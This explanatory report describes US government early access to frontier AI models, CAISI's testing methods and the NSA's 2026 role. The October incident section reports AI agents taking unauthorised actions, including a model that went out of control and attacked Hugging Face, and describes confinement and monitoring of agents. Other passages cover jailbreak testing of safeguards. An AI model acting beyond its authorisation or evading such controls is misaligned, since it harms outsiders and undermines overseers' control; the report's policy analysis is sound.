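# Early access to frontier AI models for intelligence agencies, and the Commerce Department's role in AI policy

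## What does early access mean, and which agencies are involved?

Early access to a frontier AI model means a government body can use the model before its developer releases it to outside partners or the public. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has examined unreleased models since 2024. In 2026 the Trump administration split over whether intelligence agencies, especially the National Security Agency (NSA), should take the lead instead. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and exploits software flaws to reach them.

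In May 2026, while the White House was still weighing an executive order, Rep. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told a conference panel that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. He also thought Commerce should have a role, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*. Whether intelligence agencies should have early access is a separate question from what part Commerce should play if they do, so someone can support early access and still want Commerce to run the tests.

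### The stages of a release

Which AI models count as "frontier" changes as new ones are released, and official documents use the term loosely. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive of 5 June on AI use by defence and intelligence agencies, calls for access to "the most advanced frontier models" but doesn't define the term. Three days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which uses the narrower term "covered frontier model". The NSA director gives a model this designation because its hacking ability passes a classified threshold, so a model could lead the world in biology and still not qualify.

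Developers usually give new models to their own staff first, then to progressively wider groups. Anthropic and OpenAI apparently used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in-house before releasing them, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and some models never leave the company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use these internal models for AI research, with little outside oversight.

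Outside testers get access next, if the developer invites any, and they rarely get long. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys testing practice and reports arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, two of the better-known testing bodies, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

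After the testers, a developer may give access to trusted partners, which are companies and other bodies chosen to receive the model before the public does. The best-known case is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for its Mythos model. A preview of Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use to break in) across major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Partners with early access to such a model can fix their own software before attackers have the same tool. The last stage is public release, which a developer can postpone indefinitely.

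What counts as "early" depends on the arrangement. Under the June 2026 order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". So if a company plans to give a model to banks and software makers on 1 October, the government could get access on 1 September, and the public might get the model in November or never. CAISI's agreements with developers provide for evaluation before a model is "publicly available", according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that houses the centre. Under those agreements, access would still count as early if it came after the partners got the model but before the public did.

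Thirty days is also the maximum, and the order sets no minimum. It cannot be read as requiring government approval before release. The order lets developers ask about models still under development, so a cooperative company could involve the government sooner. But a company may already have been using a model internally for some time when officials see it, even if they see it a month before the trusted partners do.

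### Testing, defence and operations

A government body might want early access to a model for three purposes, and most disagreements about early access arise because people have different purposes in mind.

Access for testing means measuring what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network or help someone make a chemical weapon. The developer can use the findings to improve its safeguards, and officials can use them to prepare. Access for defence means using the model to find and fix flaws in one's own systems before an attacker finds them. Access for operations means using the model for spying or military work, where flaws in other people's systems can be exploited.

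These purposes call for different terms of access. A tester can manage with a few weeks and a modest number of queries. A defender has a lot of code to check and needs enough lead time to write and install the repairs. An operator wants the model for as long as it stays useful, with some assurance that the developer can't switch it off during a mission. An argument for one purpose therefore doesn't carry over to the others. For example, the NSA needs Mythos to secure military networks, but that alone is no reason for it to judge which models are dangerous. Nor does CAISI's skill at measurement justify keeping a model from the people who defend classified systems.

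The purposes are easy to confuse. Himes's phrase "hacking tools" could mean tools for finding security flaws in American networks or for breaking into foreign ones, and the NSA does both.

The official texts only partly separate testing, defence and operations. The June 2026 order deals mainly with testing and defence. It sets up classified tests and directs the government to help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. NSPM-11 covers operations. It calls for national security staff to have the best models "without delay" and directs agencies to close the gap between what the public can use and what their own workforce can use. Taken literally, this requires agencies only to match the public's access, not to get models earlier.

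The order's 30-day clause does not specify what the government may do with a model during the window. It leaves "use" requirements to a framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 but had not published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the window as time to probe models for "offensive and defensive cyber applications". Probing a model for offensive uses is still testing, and the order does not specify whether an agency may then put those uses into practice.

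### Queries, safeguards and weights

"Access" covers several technical arrangements as well, and they differ a great deal in how much power they hand over.

The most limited kind of access is black-box access, in which the user sends the model questions or tasks through an interface and sees only its responses. Most outside testers work this way, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Black-box access makes a model's abilities hard to test, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters. A tester who asks for a working cyberattack and gets a refusal learns something about the safeguards but very little about whether the model could produce one.

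Developers can get round this by supplying a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, sometimes called a "helpful-only" model. They frequently do so for CAISI, as NIST confirmed in its May announcement. The tester still only sends queries, but the answers reflect the model's capabilities much more closely. Such a version would help an attacker just as readily, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues raise the possibility that a malicious evaluator could use one to carry out a cyberattack. A model that doesn't refuse is also a better tool for an agency whose lawful work includes hacking, so a version supplied for testing is close to what an operator would want.

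The fullest form of access is a copy of the model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and alter it, and the developer can neither monitor them nor cut them off. Leading American developers therefore guard the weights of their best models closely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new oversight institutions, suggests that government testing could nonetheless come to require "perhaps the weights themselves".

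As a middle option, a developer can let testers use a controlled interface to inspect a model's internal calculations or retrain it for a particular test, while the weights stay on the company's machines. This gives more reliable results than queries alone, but it can also leak information about the model. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal details of its size and design.

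None of the three documents, the June 2026 order, NIST's announcement and NSPM-11, mentions model weights. But NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. If an agency can only query a model on the company's own servers, the company can close the account. A contract might be enough to satisfy the requirement, but a copy of the model on government computers would satisfy it more surely. A copy would also give the agency far more access than any tester needs.

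### The agencies and their missions

The NSA is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. It is legally responsible for collecting intelligence from foreign communications and protecting "national security systems", the government's classified and military networks. It is the only agency discussed here with a strong interest in all three kinds of access.

The Director of National Intelligence, a position Congress created in 2004, coordinates the intelligence agencies but does not command the NSA's daily work. The June 2026 order does not mention the director, while NSPM-11 gives the director's office a role in buying models and puts it in charge of studying foreign AI. Since October 2026 the director, Jay Clayton, has also led the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force covered in TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*.

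The Defense Department is a large buyer of AI and a large target for hackers. The NSA is part of the department, so the June 2026 order assigns the agency's tasks to the defence secretary, acting "through the Director of NSA".

The Commerce Department promotes American trade and industry, and three of its parts are involved. NIST has set measurement standards since 1901, but has no general power to make companies follow them. CAISI, inside NIST, signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons. The commerce secretary sets its mission. Congress has not written the centre into law, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May 2026. Unlike CAISI, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has binding power over companies, because it administers export controls.

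The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks. It can issue binding instructions to civilian agencies, but mostly has to persuade the private companies that run power grids and hospitals.

The Treasury manages the government's finances and looks after the stability of the financial system, including banks' security against hackers. The June 2026 order made it the lead agency for a clearinghouse where government and industry share newly found vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs.

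The Energy Department maintains the nuclear arsenal and runs the national laboratories, which own some of the world's most powerful computers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the Genesis Mission, a programme the department leads to speed up science with AI. Few other agencies have its combination of computing power and nuclear weapons expertise.

The National Cyber Director, whose office Congress created in 2021, advises the president on cybersecurity policy. The director mainly tries to coordinate the other bodies, and doesn't run any networks or spying operations.

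| Body | Mission | Main interest in frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Foreign communications intelligence; security of classified and military systems | Testing, defence and operations |
| Director of National Intelligence | Coordination of the intelligence agencies | Operations; knowledge of foreign AI |
| Defense Department | Military operations and deterrence | Operations; defence of military networks |
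| Commerce: NIST and CAISI | Measurement and voluntary standards | Testing |
| Commerce: BIS | Export controls | Deciding which technology to keep from rivals |
| CISA | Security of civilian networks and infrastructure | Defence |
| Treasury | Public finances and financial stability | Defence, especially of banks |
| Energy | Nuclear weapons, national laboratories, energy | Testing; national security research |
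| National Cyber Director | Advice to the president on cybersecurity | Coordination of the others |

### The renamings of 2025 and 2026

Several of these bodies changed their names during the dispute, which makes the documents harder to follow. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a turn away from regulation and towards innovation.

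Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), then told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and that the order changes no statute and leaves earlier documents as they are. The new term is awkward because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that outdoes humans at practically everything, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out, while the government's term covers every system that meets the statutory definition of AI, however modest.

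CAISI accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly identical to the 2025 version, with "SI" replacing "AI". The NSA's AI Security Center now appears as the Super Intelligence Security Center, for example in the joint guidance with CAISSI and CISA that ExecutiveGov reported. On 13 November the Defense Department turned its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office into the Super Intelligence Office without changing its programmes, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, which is why the two White House documents of June 2026 refer to a Secretary of War.

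## How does the Commerce Department test frontier models?

CAISI gives a model sets of tasks, such as attacking a piece of test software, and compares its scores with those of earlier models. It often tests American models before release, under voluntary agreements with five developers. It can't require the developers to act on the results.

### The 2024 division of labour

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute, at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk.

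Two months later Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which divided testing between Commerce and the security agencies (Executive Office of the President, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024). Commerce became the main point of contact for developers and took charge of unclassified testing of models before their release. Its tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", roughly a model's ability to act without human direction. Where appropriate, they were also to cover risks to civil rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

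Some tests need secret information. For example, to learn whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers must compare its answers with what weapons designers know. The memorandum assigned classified tests to agencies that hold such information. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid tests of how much a model could speed up offensive hacking if someone misused it. The Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological risks and complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. For chemical and biological weapons, the memorandum called for a plan for future classified tests, with safeguards so that nobody would mistake the testing for weapons development. It also gave the Energy Department 270 days to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run these tests.

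Any agency that tested a model had to share its findings with the Commerce Department's institute within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. If an agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer. The NSA was therefore a specialist tester in a system centred on Commerce. But the institute had no say over whether a model suited the government's own national security work, which each agency decided for itself.

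The institute set up the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024 to bring the testing agencies together. It included members from the Defense Department, including the NSA, and from Energy, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, experts from across government still give CAISI feedback through the taskforce. The memorandum's testing provisions don't mention it.

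All of the memorandum's deadlines for building these tests fell after President Trump took office in January 2025, so his administration had to decide how much of the plan to keep.

### New priorities under Trump

When Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce confirmed that it would remain industry's main contact, keep its voluntary agreements and continue to lead unclassified tests. The list of risks got shorter, though. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", with no mention of autonomy or civil rights, although the words "such as" left room to test for autonomy.

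CAISI also gained work that had more to do with competition than safety. It was to compare American and foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones, and resist foreign rules that would burden American companies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept CAISI in the lead on evaluating frontier models for national security risks. That September the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST reported that the models trailed the best American ones on almost every benchmark.

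On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Later that month Commerce removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without giving a reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

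### One evaluation, step by step

CAISI publishes little about its tests of unreleased American models. Its methods are easiest to see in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, so CAISI needed no agreement and tested it after release.

The Commerce Department gets the developer's consent before it evaluates an unreleased American model. Its agreements with developers cover joint research and testing before and after release.

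CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, where Z.ai could not watch the tests or change the model. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

For comparison, CAISI queried American models through cloud services, using two versions of most of them. It tested capabilities on versions without the separate filters that normally block dangerous requests, and tested safeguards on the versions available to the public. Even in the capability tests, the models kept the refusals that their developers had trained into them, so they were not fully "helpful-only" and the scores may understate what the American models could do without any restraint.

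One of CAISI's hacking benchmarks, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, CAISI gives the model a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it. The model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it completes, up to 16, from crashing the program to running any code on the target. A second benchmark uses 285 hacking puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University.

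Breaking one program is only part of a real attack, so CAISI also tests models on simulated networks. In July 2026, it and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on *The Last Ones*, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-run company.

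CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards by giving it 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added a "jailbreak", text written to get round refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without announcing any bad intent. The safeguards evidently responded more to how a request was worded than to what it would produce. Someone with a copy of the weights can also remove the refusals altogether.

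To test for biological and chemical risk, CAISI asked models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The test can therefore show that the safeguards are weak, but not that the model could help someone make a pathogen.

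To find that out, testers would have to measure "uplift", the difference a model makes to what people can achieve. For example, they might give the same laboratory task to people with and without the model. CAISI has drafted guidance on measuring uplift, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no chemical weapons test, although CAISI's mandate explicitly includes that risk. CAISI may test for it in evaluations that it doesn't publish.

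**The comparison.** These are some of the capability scores from the GLM-5.2 assessment, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on V8 | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite software in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
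| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI combines results like these with item response theory, a method from research on exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

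p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It used 15 benchmarks and 35 models for the overall ranking in the GLM-5.2 assessment.

On CAISI's scale, every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

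CAISI can also use the scale to express how far one model trails another in months. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The gap roughly indicates how long defenders have before attackers can download a model as good as a leading American one.

Two models with the same overall ability score can be good at different things. CAISI partly addresses this by calculating a separate score for hacking. Scores based on few tests are also less reliable. Kimi K3's hacking score, for instance, came from only the 41 ExploitBench tasks.

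CAISI's private benchmarks may be its most useful contribution. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. GLM-5.2 came within 6 points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but was 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models according to its developer's own results, but about eight months behind according to CAISI's.

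DeepSeek's results could be explained by training on the test questions, but also by the different kind of work PortBench involves. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it can't have picked the ones that made the model look bad.

Under the 2024 memorandum, the institute was to send its findings and any suggested fixes to the developer, the president's national security adviser and other agencies before the model's release. The developer could then decide what to change.

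Little public evidence shows how often CAISI's findings lead to changes. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and its sister model Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer vulnerabilities, or its findings may have stayed confidential, since the companies decide what goes into those reports.

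The full evaluations CAISI published between May and July 2026 covered three Chinese models and included American models only for comparison. Transformer reported that the White House halted these reports in June, but CAISI still published the ones on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July.

### Money and staff

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's announcement that month. That is about two a month since the first agreements with developers.

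CAISI did this on very little money. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its UK counterpart has about eight times as much, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer put the ratio at almost six because it added half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund to CAISI's budget. Both ratios imply a UK budget of roughly $80–90 million.

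Transformer also reported that the UK institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, but gave no headcount for either. CAISI has some very good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Hiring more people like him is hard because AI companies pay far better than the government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made that point to Congress in July when he agreed that CAISI could use more money.

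Estimates of the funding CAISI needs are well above its present budget. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law, suggested about $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with its own high-security computers. It estimates that the centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

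### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but he held the job for only four days. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Defense Department over how the military could use its models. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

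His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official then said the appointment had been interim from the start. But the department's April statement had called Fall "the next Director" and hadn't mentioned a temporary arrangement. Arvind Raman took over as acting head while continuing to direct NIST.

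CAISI still had no permanent director in November, and more staff had left. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared this would let politics influence CAISI's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

The turnover doesn't seem to have stopped the testing. Transformer's sources said in July that testing was continuing as before, and the Kimi K3 results came out within days of Fall's resignation. The turnover may have hurt recruitment more. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and Burns's removal gave them a reason to hesitate before joining.

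### What CAISI can't do

CAISI has no legal power to demand a model, and a developer can stop cooperating. If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and other officials, but it can't delay the release. No statute establishes the centre, so a commerce secretary could change its mission again or close it, although bills in Congress would make it permanent.

In 2026, the government delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reported that CAISI had only a peripheral role in that decision and in the decision to put export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, with little effect on the outcome. Officials had access to CAISI's expertise but mostly made their decisions without it, so a shortage of test results wasn't the main problem.

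CAISI's lack of power may help, because a company has less to fear from showing its most dangerous model to a body that can't punish it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. But such cooperation is least reliable when a finding would mean giving up a profitable release.

### The October 2026 incident practices

Commerce and the NSA still work together despite the dispute over who should lead. In July 2026, according to FedScoop, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 October, CAISI, CISA and the NSA's AI centre published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents during training and testing.

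The agencies were concerned with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks its operator's rules or security measures. Cases where an outsider tricks the agent into the action don't count. The National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

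Much of the advice assumes that agents will find any weakness in their confinement. Developers should give them only the access they need and keep the monitoring tools out of their reach. If an agent does something it shouldn't, the system should shut it down automatically. Before restarting it, the developer should check, for example by replaying the incident, that the new controls would have caught it.

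The guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Developers often give CAISI such models, so the guidance also matters for government testing. CAISI helped write the document and drew on its own experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Autonomy was again central to CAISI's work, after disappearing from the list of risks in its 2025 mandate.

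The work began with the AI Action Plan. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, explains that the plan asked NIST and CAISI to help build AI into incident response standards. The practices call for companies to report control incidents and near-misses to both CAISI and the NSA's centre, so neither has to get the information from the other. Sharing these reports was fairly easy because neither agency had to give up authority or hand over secrets.

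The co-founder of Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance does too little for victims. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in making this argument. Four AI companies disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions by their agents between July and October, and roughly half affected outsiders. The guidance does ask developers to notify anyone affected, but it sets no binding deadline. In one of the cases, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach.

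## How did the NSA get its role in 2026, and how does its access work?

Five months before the NSA and CAISI published that guidance together, the Trump administration was fighting over which side of the government should evaluate frontier models. The national security side got most of what it wanted. The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 let the NSA director designate covered models and left the Commerce Department with only an advisory role.

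### The dispute of May 2026

The dispute began after Anthropic announced Mythos in April and the model's hacking ability alarmed an administration that had wanted as little AI regulation as possible. By early May, White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for a response. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House's cyber office was also drafting a plan for the Defense Department to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

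Meanwhile, Commerce was expanding its own testing through three new CAISI agreements. In May, CAISI staff took down the web page about the agreements on unexplained instructions, according to a source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. The removal is consistent with a turf war but doesn't prove there was one. The White House and Commerce both declined to comment on the record, even on whether the testing programme was continuing.

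The Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. The Washington Post's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) quotes one person who called the argument a "knife fight".

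The security side also had a practical complaint. A former federal official said in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* that when intelligence agencies looked at earlier models, the companies did "a lot of hand holding" and largely provided the explanations of what a model would do. The official thought the government now knew enough to take a model and test it without that help. CAISI could have made this argument for fuller access as easily as the NSA.

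A third group didn't want a new review process. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, had suggested that future models might go through a process like drug approval. Other officials quickly distanced themselves from the idea, including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and still co-chair of the president's science council. Sacks argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months whatever American companies did, so the urgent job was to secure the country's systems. Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI.

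Shortly before the planned signing, the NSA had emerged as the likely agency for classified tests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. The order did not include the evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The intelligence community therefore gained the decisive role through the NSA, which already had hackers and classified computers, and CAISI kept its own agreements with developers.

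### The order Trump refused to sign

The White House had planned to announce the order on 21 May, but Trump postponed it hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to risk America's lead over China.

The draft soon leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The order would have let developers give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 90 days. Sacks had reportedly taken the industry's objections to Trump the night before. He argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Politico reported another reason, that some of the chief executives couldn't come to the ceremony.

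Trump signed a revised version twelve days later. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several large AI companies had helped by telling officials that their models would only get more powerful, so the White House couldn't put off an order forever. Trump approved it on the evening of 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined remotely. By then Trump thought enough of the industry would accept 30 days, though some companies had preferred closer to 14, according to a news story carried by The Portland Medium.

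Apart from the number of days, the signed order is almost identical to the leaked draft. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with making the scheme voluntary, and credits him and another White House official with pushing for the clause against mandatory licensing. But both provisions were already in the draft that Trump turned down, so if Sacks won them, he did so before 21 May.

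Commerce's role changed in one small way between the draft and the signed order. Under the draft, the departments in charge had to consult the director of NIST, but under the signed order they must consult the commerce secretary, acting through that director. This gives a cabinet member a formal say but no power to decide. The Next Web reported that a draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. Neither the text Gizmodo printed nor the signed order mentions CAISI, though an earlier version might have.

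### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of the White House's order deals with access to frontier models. It divides the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified benchmark, the threshold and the voluntary framework | Treasury; Defense Department, through the NSA director; Homeland Security, through the CISA director | National Cyber Director (for the White House chief of staff); the president's science adviser; Commerce, through the NIST director |
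| Make the determination about covered frontier models | NSA director | National Cyber Director; science adviser; CISA director; other Defense Department representatives "as appropriate" |
| Ask whether a model qualifies, and offer access to it | The developer | Nobody |
| Choose the trusted partners | The developer and the federal government together | Nobody |

The three departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified way of measuring "advanced cyber capabilities". The result may look like CAISI's ExploitBench, with secret tasks and a secret pass mark. The order doesn't put any one department in charge, although the Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead on the benchmark and the Treasury as the lead on a framework for companies to disclose their models.

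The NSA director then makes "such a determination", but the order isn't entirely clear about which determination it means. The phrase follows an instruction to determine the threshold, so a strict reader could conclude that the director only sets the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* takes it to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold. That is the usual reading, and it fits a later clause that lets developers ask whether a particular model qualifies. The difference may not matter much, because setting the threshold largely determines which models meet it.

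Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. Partner access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but the order has no criteria for choosing the partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. The order also doesn't settle what happens if a company wants a partner that officials don't.

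A company that refuses to hand over a model still can't opt out of the "covered" label, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute noted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. In practice, the NSA would struggle to score an unreleased model it couldn't run, but the label is harder to avoid once the model is on sale.

The last clause means section 3 cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. It does not ban licensing under other laws, and section 5 leaves officials' powers under those laws unchanged.

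The government soon used those other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, Commerce imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then launched it broadly on 9 July after the administration agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies can't treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is liberal and often criticises Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called the arrangement de facto licensing.

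Sacks's warning that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory therefore looks fairly accurate. But the pressure on companies came from export controls, which the government could have used even if Trump had never signed the order.

### Thirty days before what?

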